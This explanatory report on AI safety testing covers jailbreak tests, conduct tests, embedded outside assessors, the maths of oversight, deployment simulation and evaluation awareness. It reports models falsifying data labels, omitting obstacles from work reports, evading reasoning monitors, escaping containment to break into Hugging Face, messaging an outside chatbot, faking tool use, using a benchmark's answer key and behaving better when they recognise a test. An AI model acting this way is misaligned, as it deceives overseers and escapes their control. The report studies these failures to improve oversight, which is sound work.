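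The second layer matters because attackers may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI may turn them off for trusted customers. The 2.1 percent figure needs some interpretation because Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. That is less dangerous than full cooperation, but SecureBio warns that a user could apply the same advice to a harmful sequence.

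A perfect score covers only the requests in the test. Attackers also use jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and they can keep inventing new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes separate tests for fixed jailbreaks and for those that develop over a conversation. When OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

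### Testing how the model tends to behave

A model can also do damage when nobody is trying to misuse it. Conduct tests put it in a realistic situation, often with an obstacle or a temptation, and record what it does. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test with a broken search tool, where an honest model would admit that the search failed. Another test uses a "honeypot", a weakness that testers plant to see whether the model exploits it.

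Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, includes a conduct test of GPT-6 Astra in its *Scheming research*. The model falsified labels, the categories assigned to pieces of data, in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless did not consider the result substantial evidence either way. Even if the lower rate held in real use, the model would falsify labels in about 170 of every 100,000 similar tasks.

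Test results should be read with caution, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness, known as evaluation awareness, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also found that the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, although the two behaved similarly in most conduct tests. Researchers study separately how well such tests predict behaviour in use.

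Developers try to make tests more realistic by taking them from real work. OpenAI replays records from Codex, its coding assistant, to see what a new model would have done in the same situation. It also turns past failures into tests.

### Deciding and publishing

The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants to end the leadership's power to overrule the group. Senior leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position, so they have reasons to release a model that the group would hold back.

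The process can take less than three weeks. SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported its first findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. This was enough time to find one fault and confirm the repair, but it would leave little time to fix a problem that required weeks of retraining.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, so customers and researchers could study the results as soon as the model was available, but they couldn't object beforehand.

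### Review before staff use

A model can cause harm before its release, because the developer's staff use it first and it may act on real computers during training. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped its restrictions during a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how limited staff use of another model had exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to that model while it built new tests and safeguards. At the time, the Future of Life Institute was advising OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it became widespread.

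OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets stricter rules. It divides a model's life into three stages (research, use by staff and use by outsiders) and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from one stage to the next. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes each stage in detail.

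During research, OpenAI relies on containment rather than the model's training to prevent harm. It cuts frontier training off from the internet and monitors everything the models produce. It also has its strongest models attack the containment to look for weaknesses.

When OpenAI's staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal Slack messages. Before this use begins, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily a monitor could catch it. A model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch than one that doesn't. OpenAI also uses the same classifiers for staff as for the public.

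Before release, OpenAI runs more tests and checks the warnings that its monitors raised during staff use. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. Staff use gives OpenAI evidence from real work before millions of people have the model, but it also puts at risk the company's own systems and anyone the model can reach online.

### Safety cases

The Hugging Face break-in happened at the research stage, so a review before staff use would not have prevented it. For that stage, OpenAI plans to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

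The early guidelines for these safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's work includes examples of each. Cutting training off from the internet is a technical safeguard. Operational practices include how quickly people respond to an alarm. When a model in training got messages out to an external chatbot on 20 September, monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this doesn't shorten the time it takes someone to give the order. After the incident, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

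OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It is still writing a framework for them, so the guidelines don't yet set fixed criteria that a training run could fail.

Apollo Research's current work at OpenAI shows what the argument might look like. Apollo is examining four claims from the company's announcement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*): that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims depend on one another. For example, a clean record from internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Monitoring is already a weak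 point, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began using independent pre-release evaluations with GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined risks such as deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. These teams mostly tested the model itself. "Embedded" assessors work inside the company and can also examine how it trained and monitored the model.

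Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff "employee-like" access, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

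The government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre CAISI, also need developers' consent to test a model before release. OpenAI includes findings from the British institute in its system cards.

| Assessor | Access | What the public can read | The developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR's reports | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
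| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's findings | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
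| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety case documents | One report, on released models only | Approves the staff, decides on further access and can request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
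| AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | Findings in developers' system cards, among other places | Decides whether to give access |
| CAISI | Models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings | No announced duty to publish | Decides whether to give access |

The rule on unreleased models seriously restricts what Transluce can publish. It will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish any results about that model. If it found a problem there, the board's Safety and Security Committee would learn of it from the complete report, but the public version would leave it out.

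### Can an assessor be independent of its host?

Critics object that the developer chooses its assessors, controls what they see and may edit what they publish. Assessors also have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Transluce, for instance, plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with the developer. These concerns are strongest for Goodfire. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

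Limited access is a problem even for an assessor with no such ties. Sam Altman promised in September that assessors would get employee-like access, but Transluce says it does not have it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the people most likely to know about a hidden problem from coming forward.

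OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The contracts give the assessors some protection. Transluce is taking no payment and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Both assessors can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

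Some delays and redactions have good reasons. A report that described an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. Redactions that protect commercial secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at the company, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers can't tell whether that evidence would have changed their minds. METR worked under a similar restriction in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the companies approved any non-public information it disclosed.

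Even under these arrangements, METR said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the speed-up. An assessor that can publish unwelcome conclusions and disclose what it was refused is much more useful than one that can't. But nobody outside the company and its assessors can check the redacted evidence. OpenAI's board committee receives Transluce's full report, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company. Giving the full report to a regulator in confidence would be a stronger check.

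### Test records as evidence

A good test record shows which version of a model the testers examined, when and under what conditions they examined it, and what they found. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra does this, and it also shows that OpenAI changed the model after hearing about a fault. Without an outside report, the public would have only the developer's word that the fault had existed and the repair had worked.

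The same report does not show that this prevented any harm. Even before the repair, the versions with all their safeguards on had blocked every request in the DNA screening test, so training the model to refuse added a second barrier behind one that was already working in the test. Knowing whether the second barrier prevented an attack would require knowing whether an attacker would otherwise have got past the classifiers, received useful help, obtained the DNA and used it.

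## What theory predicts about tests, overseers and layers of safeguards

With all its safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's DNA screening test. Basic probability gives an upper limit on how often a system with a perfect score could still fail. Similar arithmetic shows when an overseer reduces errors and how much a second or third safeguard adds. The calculations below use illustrative numbers.

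### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 uses. If people use the system a million times a day, the result is still compatible with about 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

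Even this bound is optimistic, because it assumes that the trials resemble real use and that each one adds new information. If testers run 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model responds to a given prompt the same way every time, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as 100 trials. The bound is then 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day.

The bound also assumes that requests arrive at random, so it doesn't apply to attackers, who search for the rare prompt that works and then reuse it. A jailbreak that is one prompt in a million might never appear in a test and still work for everyone who has a copy.

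Counting failures is therefore a good way to test for common, moderate faults such as garbled transcripts. If a single failure would be a disaster, developers cannot run enough trials and need other evidence, such as proof that containment would hold even if the model misbehaved.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A human reviewer can correct a system's wrong recommendations but also overturn its correct ones. Suppose a reviewer overturns 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 5 percent of correct ones. Each recommendation is a yes or a no, so overturning a wrong one always corrects it. The table shows the results when she reviews 10,000 cases from a reliable system and 10,000 from a poor one.

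| | Reliable system | Poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations before review | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations she misses | 20 | 400 |
| Correct recommendations she overturns | 495 | 400 |
| Errors after review | 515 | 800 |

The same reviewer multiplies the reliable system's errors by five and cuts the poor system's errors by more than half. To find where she starts to help, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those that she catches, and f the share of correct ones that she overturns. Her review removes e × h errors and adds (1 − e) × f, and the two are equal when:

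e = f / (h + f) = 0.05 / 0.85 ≈ 0.059

She therefore reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 6 percent of the time. Counting errors this way treats both kinds as equally harmful. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place did ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the threshold would fall to about 0.6 percent, and her review of the reliable system would be worthwhile.

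Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this problem with signal detection theory, which models how people distinguish signal from noise. Each output gives the reviewer some evidence that it may be wrong. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too. The reviewer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Her response bias is how readily she reports an error on given evidence, and it depends on her threshold, the amount of evidence she requires before reporting one.

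Telling a reviewer to be more vigilant may only lower her threshold, so that she catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. The standard version of the model, where the evidence for each group follows a bell curve of the same width, gives the best threshold for the reviewer in the table. She can help the reliable system a little, but only if she almost never intervenes. At the best threshold, she would overturn only 0.1 percent of correct recommendations, which means catching only 27 percent of wrong ones, and errors would fall from 100 to about 83.

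Larger gains require higher sensitivity. Gaube and colleagues divide the task into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Their audio-quality warning could help the hiring manager with all three, because she would know which scores to doubt and why. Feedback on past decisions could also show her whether she intervenes too often.

Accuracy figures can hide these differences. A second reviewer of the poor system who missed 700 wrong recommendations and overturned 100 correct ones would also leave 800 errors, but she would need very different training. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of an AI system can shift people's thresholds without changing their accuracy, and finds that expertise did not protect them from this shift.

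A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still be useful. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article, describes a hypothetical medical tool that is right in 90 percent of cases and doctors who are right in 80 percent. If a doctor makes a yes-or-no diagnosis and overrules the tool whenever she disagrees, the final accuracy is 80 percent, with twice as many errors as the tool alone would make. To improve on the tool, she must overrule it only where she is more reliable, for instance because she has information about the patient that the tool lacks.

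An organisation can also send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. Suppose a warning program flags 500 of the reliable system's 10,000 recommendations, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Then 12 percent of the flagged cases are wrong, which is above the break-even rate. If the reviewer checks only those, she corrects 48 errors and adds 22, leaving 74. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the machine produces a set of possible answers that is likely to contain the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks this made the joint decisions more accurate.

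The model also predicts that a reviewer can go from useful to harmful when the developer improves the system, even if she works the same way as before. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies with a similar pattern, in which adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were and raised it where it was not.

All of these calculations require someone to know which outputs are wrong, and whether an output is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 40 percent of native speakers for interview and 30 percent of non-native speakers. The gap is a fault if fairness means similar outcomes for different groups, but it may not be if fairness means treating people with the same attributes alike. A manager who sees one applicant at a time can't detect the gap. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025),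 in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish what the unbiased outcome would have been, which makes it hard to prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine.

### Layers with a shared blind spot

No safeguard has to be perfect if others catch what it misses. Suppose the developer's tests miss 20 percent of the hiring tool's faults, outsiders who read its disclosures miss 30 percent, and the hiring manager misses 50 percent. If the three fail independently, the share of faults that gets past all of them is:

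0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

Independence means that a fault the tests missed is no harder than any other for the next layer to catch. But some faults are hard for everyone. If one fault in ten is invisible to all three layers, and the percentages above apply only to the rest, the share becomes:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.127

That is 12.7 percent, more than four times the 3 percent with independent layers. Adding layers also helps much less in this case. A fourth layer that caught half of the visible faults would reduce the share only to 11.4 percent, whereas with independent layers it would halve the share to 1.5 percent.

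An evaluator who studied each layer separately would not notice the problem. Even if the layers missed exactly 20, 30 and 50 percent of all faults, including the invisible ones, 11 percent would still get through all three. To detect this, the evaluator would have to follow the same faults through every layer, for example by planting some in the system, though planting would leave out any fault that nobody had thought of.

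Layers often share a blind spot because they rely on the same information. If the developer tests the hiring tool only on native speakers, the accuracy figure it publishes comes from those tests, and the manager reads the same figure in the instructions. One omission then weakens all three safeguards. Evaluation awareness could have a similar effect in frontier models, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass both the developer's tests and an outside assessor's. An assessor who studied the model's internal workings or its record in real use would be more likely to find something the tests missed.

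The same problem affects human reviewers. Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their judgement separately from the system or through it. A manager who watches the video before she sees the score forms a mostly separate opinion, but if she reads only the transcript, her opinion will reflect its errors. Their example of close dependence is a surgeon who sees a patient's internal structures through a digital overlay. If the overlay were misplaced, the surgeon's picture of the anatomy would be wrong too.

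One layer can also weaken another. If the developer relies on the manager to catch faults and cuts its own testing until it misses 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent, three otherwise independent layers let through 9 percent instead of 3 percent. But layers that concentrate on each other's weaknesses can do better than independent ones. For example, a trade union could collect complaints from rejected applicants with foreign accents, the group for which the developer's tests were weakest.

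### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments want to use algorithms that may be inaccurate, biased or hard to understand, and they require human oversight as a protection.
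2. People can't reliably provide it. They accept wrong outputs and overrule correct ones, and training and explanations do not consistently help.
3. The requirement therefore leaves most of the algorithm's faults in place.
4. It nevertheless reassures courts, officials and the public, because a person appears to have the final word.
5. Agencies therefore adopt flawed algorithms that they would otherwise have had to repair or reject, and they and their suppliers can avoid responsibility for the harm.

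*State v. Loomis* (2016) illustrates the fourth step. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, partly because they were free to disagree with it. That freedom protects defendants only if judges can tell when a score is unreliable.

Green also argues that even effective oversight could legitimise an unjust system. A program that looked for welfare fraud only in poor neighbourhoods would be unfair to the people who live there even if a reviewer corrected every miscalculated score.

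The second step is too general, since a reviewer who makes a reliable system worse can improve a poor one. The fourth step has better support. In-Mind reports a growing number of studies in which people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a human is involved. Organisations can also gain legally by adding a person. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights in EU data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a nominal reviewer may be enough to remove those rights. They call reassuring language of this kind "humanwashing".

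The fifth step is the hardest to establish. Without an oversight rule, an agency might drop a flawed algorithm, but it might also run the algorithm without a reviewer. Green's conclusion depends on agencies commonly dropping flawed algorithms, and the arguments about human error do not show that they would.

Defenders of oversight reply that bad working conditions explain many of the failures. Sterz and colleagues accept that the research is mixed, but cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. If overseers fail because they lack authority, knowledge or attention, an organisation can try to supply what is missing. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue for better design, with developers and compliance officers supporting the person who checks individual outputs. They concede that poorly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and that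 some systems may be impossible to oversee in real time.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight for reasons beyond catching errors. People, unlike AI systems, can be held liable. They can also respond to circumstances that a fixed rule ignores. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after learning that a student's marks are poor because the student cares for siblings at home. These are real benefits, but liability can turn into the problem Green describes if the liable person had no realistic chance of noticing the fault.

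The two sides partly agree, because Green does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. This pre-deployment check would cover the person and the algorithm together. The EDPS likewise defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

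Green's demand for evidence is the strongest part of his case. The reviewer in the table had the same skill with both systems, so nobody could tell from her training or authority whether she was reducing errors or adding them. His claim that oversight rules increase the use of flawed algorithms is plausible but still a conjecture.

### Would companies disclose anyway?

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose the quality of their products even when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

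Suppose the quality of hiring tools is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own tool's score but buyers do not. If every developer stays silent, buyers assume each tool scores 50, the average, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing it. Buyers then infer that the silent developers score below 50 and assume an average of 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to publish too. This process, called unravelling, continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish.

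The argument assumes that developers know their scores and that buyers know they do. But a developer may never have tested its tool on people with foreign accents. If buyers believe that half of all developers have no result to publish, they judge silence less harshly, and unravelling stops early. In this example, developers that ran the test and scored below about 41 do better by staying silent, because buyers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran it. Developers may also avoid running a test that could embarrass them.

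A law can partly fix this by requiring developers to say whether they ran a particular test. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to disclose if they used no outside evaluators.

Buyers must also be able to trust what they read. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that a company can stay silent but cannot lie. Outsiders often can't check an AI developer's claims, and a developer with results from 20 tests can truthfully publish only the best five. The argument also assumes that disclosure has few drawbacks, but detailed test results may reveal trade secrets, help attackers or give evidence to people who want to sue. A good developer may therefore stay silent for reasons unrelated to quality, and a bad one can claim the same reasons.

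Everyone must also agree on what a good result is. A regulator sees a high score on a hacking test as a warning that the model is more dangerous, but a security company may see it as a reason to buy the model. Publishing the score could therefore win the developer customers.

Finally, the people who react to a developer's silence must care about the harm. Rejected applicants suffer from a hiring tool's mistakes, although the employer chooses the tool. An employer that never learns which suitable candidates it has lost has little reason to avoid a developer that discloses nothing, so the pressure to disclose may never begin.

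## Do pre-release tests predict behaviour in use?

Published test results help buyers and regulators only if a model behaves in use roughly as it did in the tests. Researchers call this predictive validity, and they measure it by recording what a test predicts and comparing that with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison for several versions of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

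### Replaying real conversations

Ordinary safety tests use prompts that someone wrote or selected because they are difficult. Such prompts are rare in everyday use, so a model's failure rate on them does not show how often users will meet the same failure. Deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues studied, starts from conversations that people have already had with an earlier model:

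1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use AI graders with fixed instructions to count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results.

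For example, if a user asked the old model to look up a fact, the new model answers the same request, and a grader checks whether it ran a search or only reported running one.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about the use of tools. OpenAI left out business customers, its coding assistant, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let it use their data, so the results describe only ordinary chat.

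### How accurate the forecasts were

Knowing whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common helps in deciding whether to release a model. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 percent) and the existing tests 7 times (54 percent, close to chance). The gap is large, but the sample is small. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

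The existing tests missed one change in real use and got the direction of another wrong. No model failed any of the prompts about extremism, although extremist content in real use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. On prompts about violent wrongdoing, the failure rate rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted the right direction in both cases.

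Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measured the error as a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

An error of 1 means a perfect forecast, and an error of 2 means the forecast was twice or half the real rate. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5. This accuracy is enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to show that a rate is just below a fixed limit.

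The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning about these categories, but they can't know in advance which ones they will be.

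The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the real results. The headline figures for GPT-5.4 come from the April forecasts, with some data errors corrected. With the March forecasts, the simulation's advantage over the existing tests in predicting rates could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.13). The method is promising, but there is still little evidence that it works better than existing tests before a release, when the decision is made.

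### What a replay can miss

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real setup, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

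Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the method can discover a new problem. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later replayed that release. But this was only one behaviour, a fairly common one, and they already knew about it.

Like any test of limited size, a replay of past conversations can miss very rare failures. It also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

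AI agents raise a further problem because they act on files, websites and other systems. An unreleased model that replayed an old task on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the systems' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They then had a third model pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time. Once the imitator had the original records, the code and other aids, the figure rose to 49.5 percent, which is close to guessing. This shows that a model could barely tell the simulated records from real ones, but it does not show that the simulation predicts harm accurately.

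Only OpenAI has its private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main study. The researchers also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64 percent of the time. Outside assessors could use public data as a rough check, but not as a substitute for recent conversations.

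### When a chatbot controls a robot

A model that behaves well in chat may behave badly when a company connects it to another system. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models the same eleven tasks in six settings, from answering a question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm. Each instruction was harmless, but the scene contained a danger. In one task, the only free place to put a kitchen knife was a child's toy box.

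The models took the dangerous action in 14 percent of runs in chat and 47 percent when they controlled the arm. The whole increase came from the three downloadable models. One of these, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 percent to 80 percent. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase. In chat, DeepSeek's model was as safe as OpenAI's, so a buyer who compared only chat results would have had no reason to expect the difference.

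In 73 percent of the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so most of the failures were not caused by missing the danger. The robot was simulated, so the study compares two kinds of test and does not measure accidents in homes or laboratories. It still shows that a safety result can depend as much on the setting as on the model.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

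To measure evaluation awareness, researchers can ask a model whether a conversation is a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for signs of recognition in its internal workings. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about it while doing the task, so asking can overstate awareness. Searching the written reasoning can miss awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

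The rates in the table depend heavily on the method, but all are far higher in tests than in ordinary use. The first three rows come from Williams and colleagues and concern GPT-5.2. The last row gives Anthropic's figures for its Claude models, as summarised in *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026).

| What researchers measured | In tests | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
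| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others are monitoring or grading it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Internal signs that the model recognises a test | 26% of problems in a coding benchmark; 16% of a test of destructive coding | Under 1% |

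Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, explained many of the near-perfect scores in the first row. Replayed conversations contain fewer of these clues. All three awareness rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute placed four models in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A model might recognise such a test from its environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake results, or from the task itself. To separate the two, the researchers reran ordinary coding tasks from the institute's own work in the simulation. Most models could not tell the simulated records from the real ones, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62 percent of the time. The models could still recognise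 the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the situation was unusually sensitive.

Better simulation can remove fake-looking tools, but it can't make an extraordinary situation look routine. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the model would face the same tasks in use, because it would be just as likely to treat them as a test there. Their argument does not cover tests of situations that developers hope will never arise in use.

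When allowed to write out its reasoning, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1 percent of cases, compared with 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the institute could not read its reasoning, so the zero is not evidence that it was unaware. The AI program running the test could also retry when a model became suspicious, which lowers the rate if researchers count only the final attempt.

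The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but people checked a sample of these and judged every case in the sample to be a false alarm. Souly and colleagues warn that their tests would probably miss a model that sabotaged work only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

### Does awareness change the results?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore separates a model's internal signal that it is in a test from any change in its behaviour. Similarly, models in the institute's records mentioned a possible test and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

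The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that changed that awareness directly. OpenAI and Apollo Research saw more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they inserted reasoning about being tested. In the same work, training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. As Vishwarupe and colleagues explain, this reduction is harder to interpret because part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

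A model that recognises a test can also score higher than its ability warrants. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key, so the score no longer measured research skill alone.

In other studies, awareness of being tested made almost no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared how 15 models responded to hints in a user's message and in the output of a tool. When the researchers removed every record in which a model's reasoning treated the task as a test, the gap between the two kinds of hint shrank by no more than 0.002 for any model. However, this removed only 2.7 percent of the records with user hints and 0.9 percent of those with tool hints, and the filter could not catch awareness that a model did not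 write down. Models may also have little reason to change their behaviour in a test with no obvious right way to behave.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer accepts anything up to 10 percent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, then:

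rate in use = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

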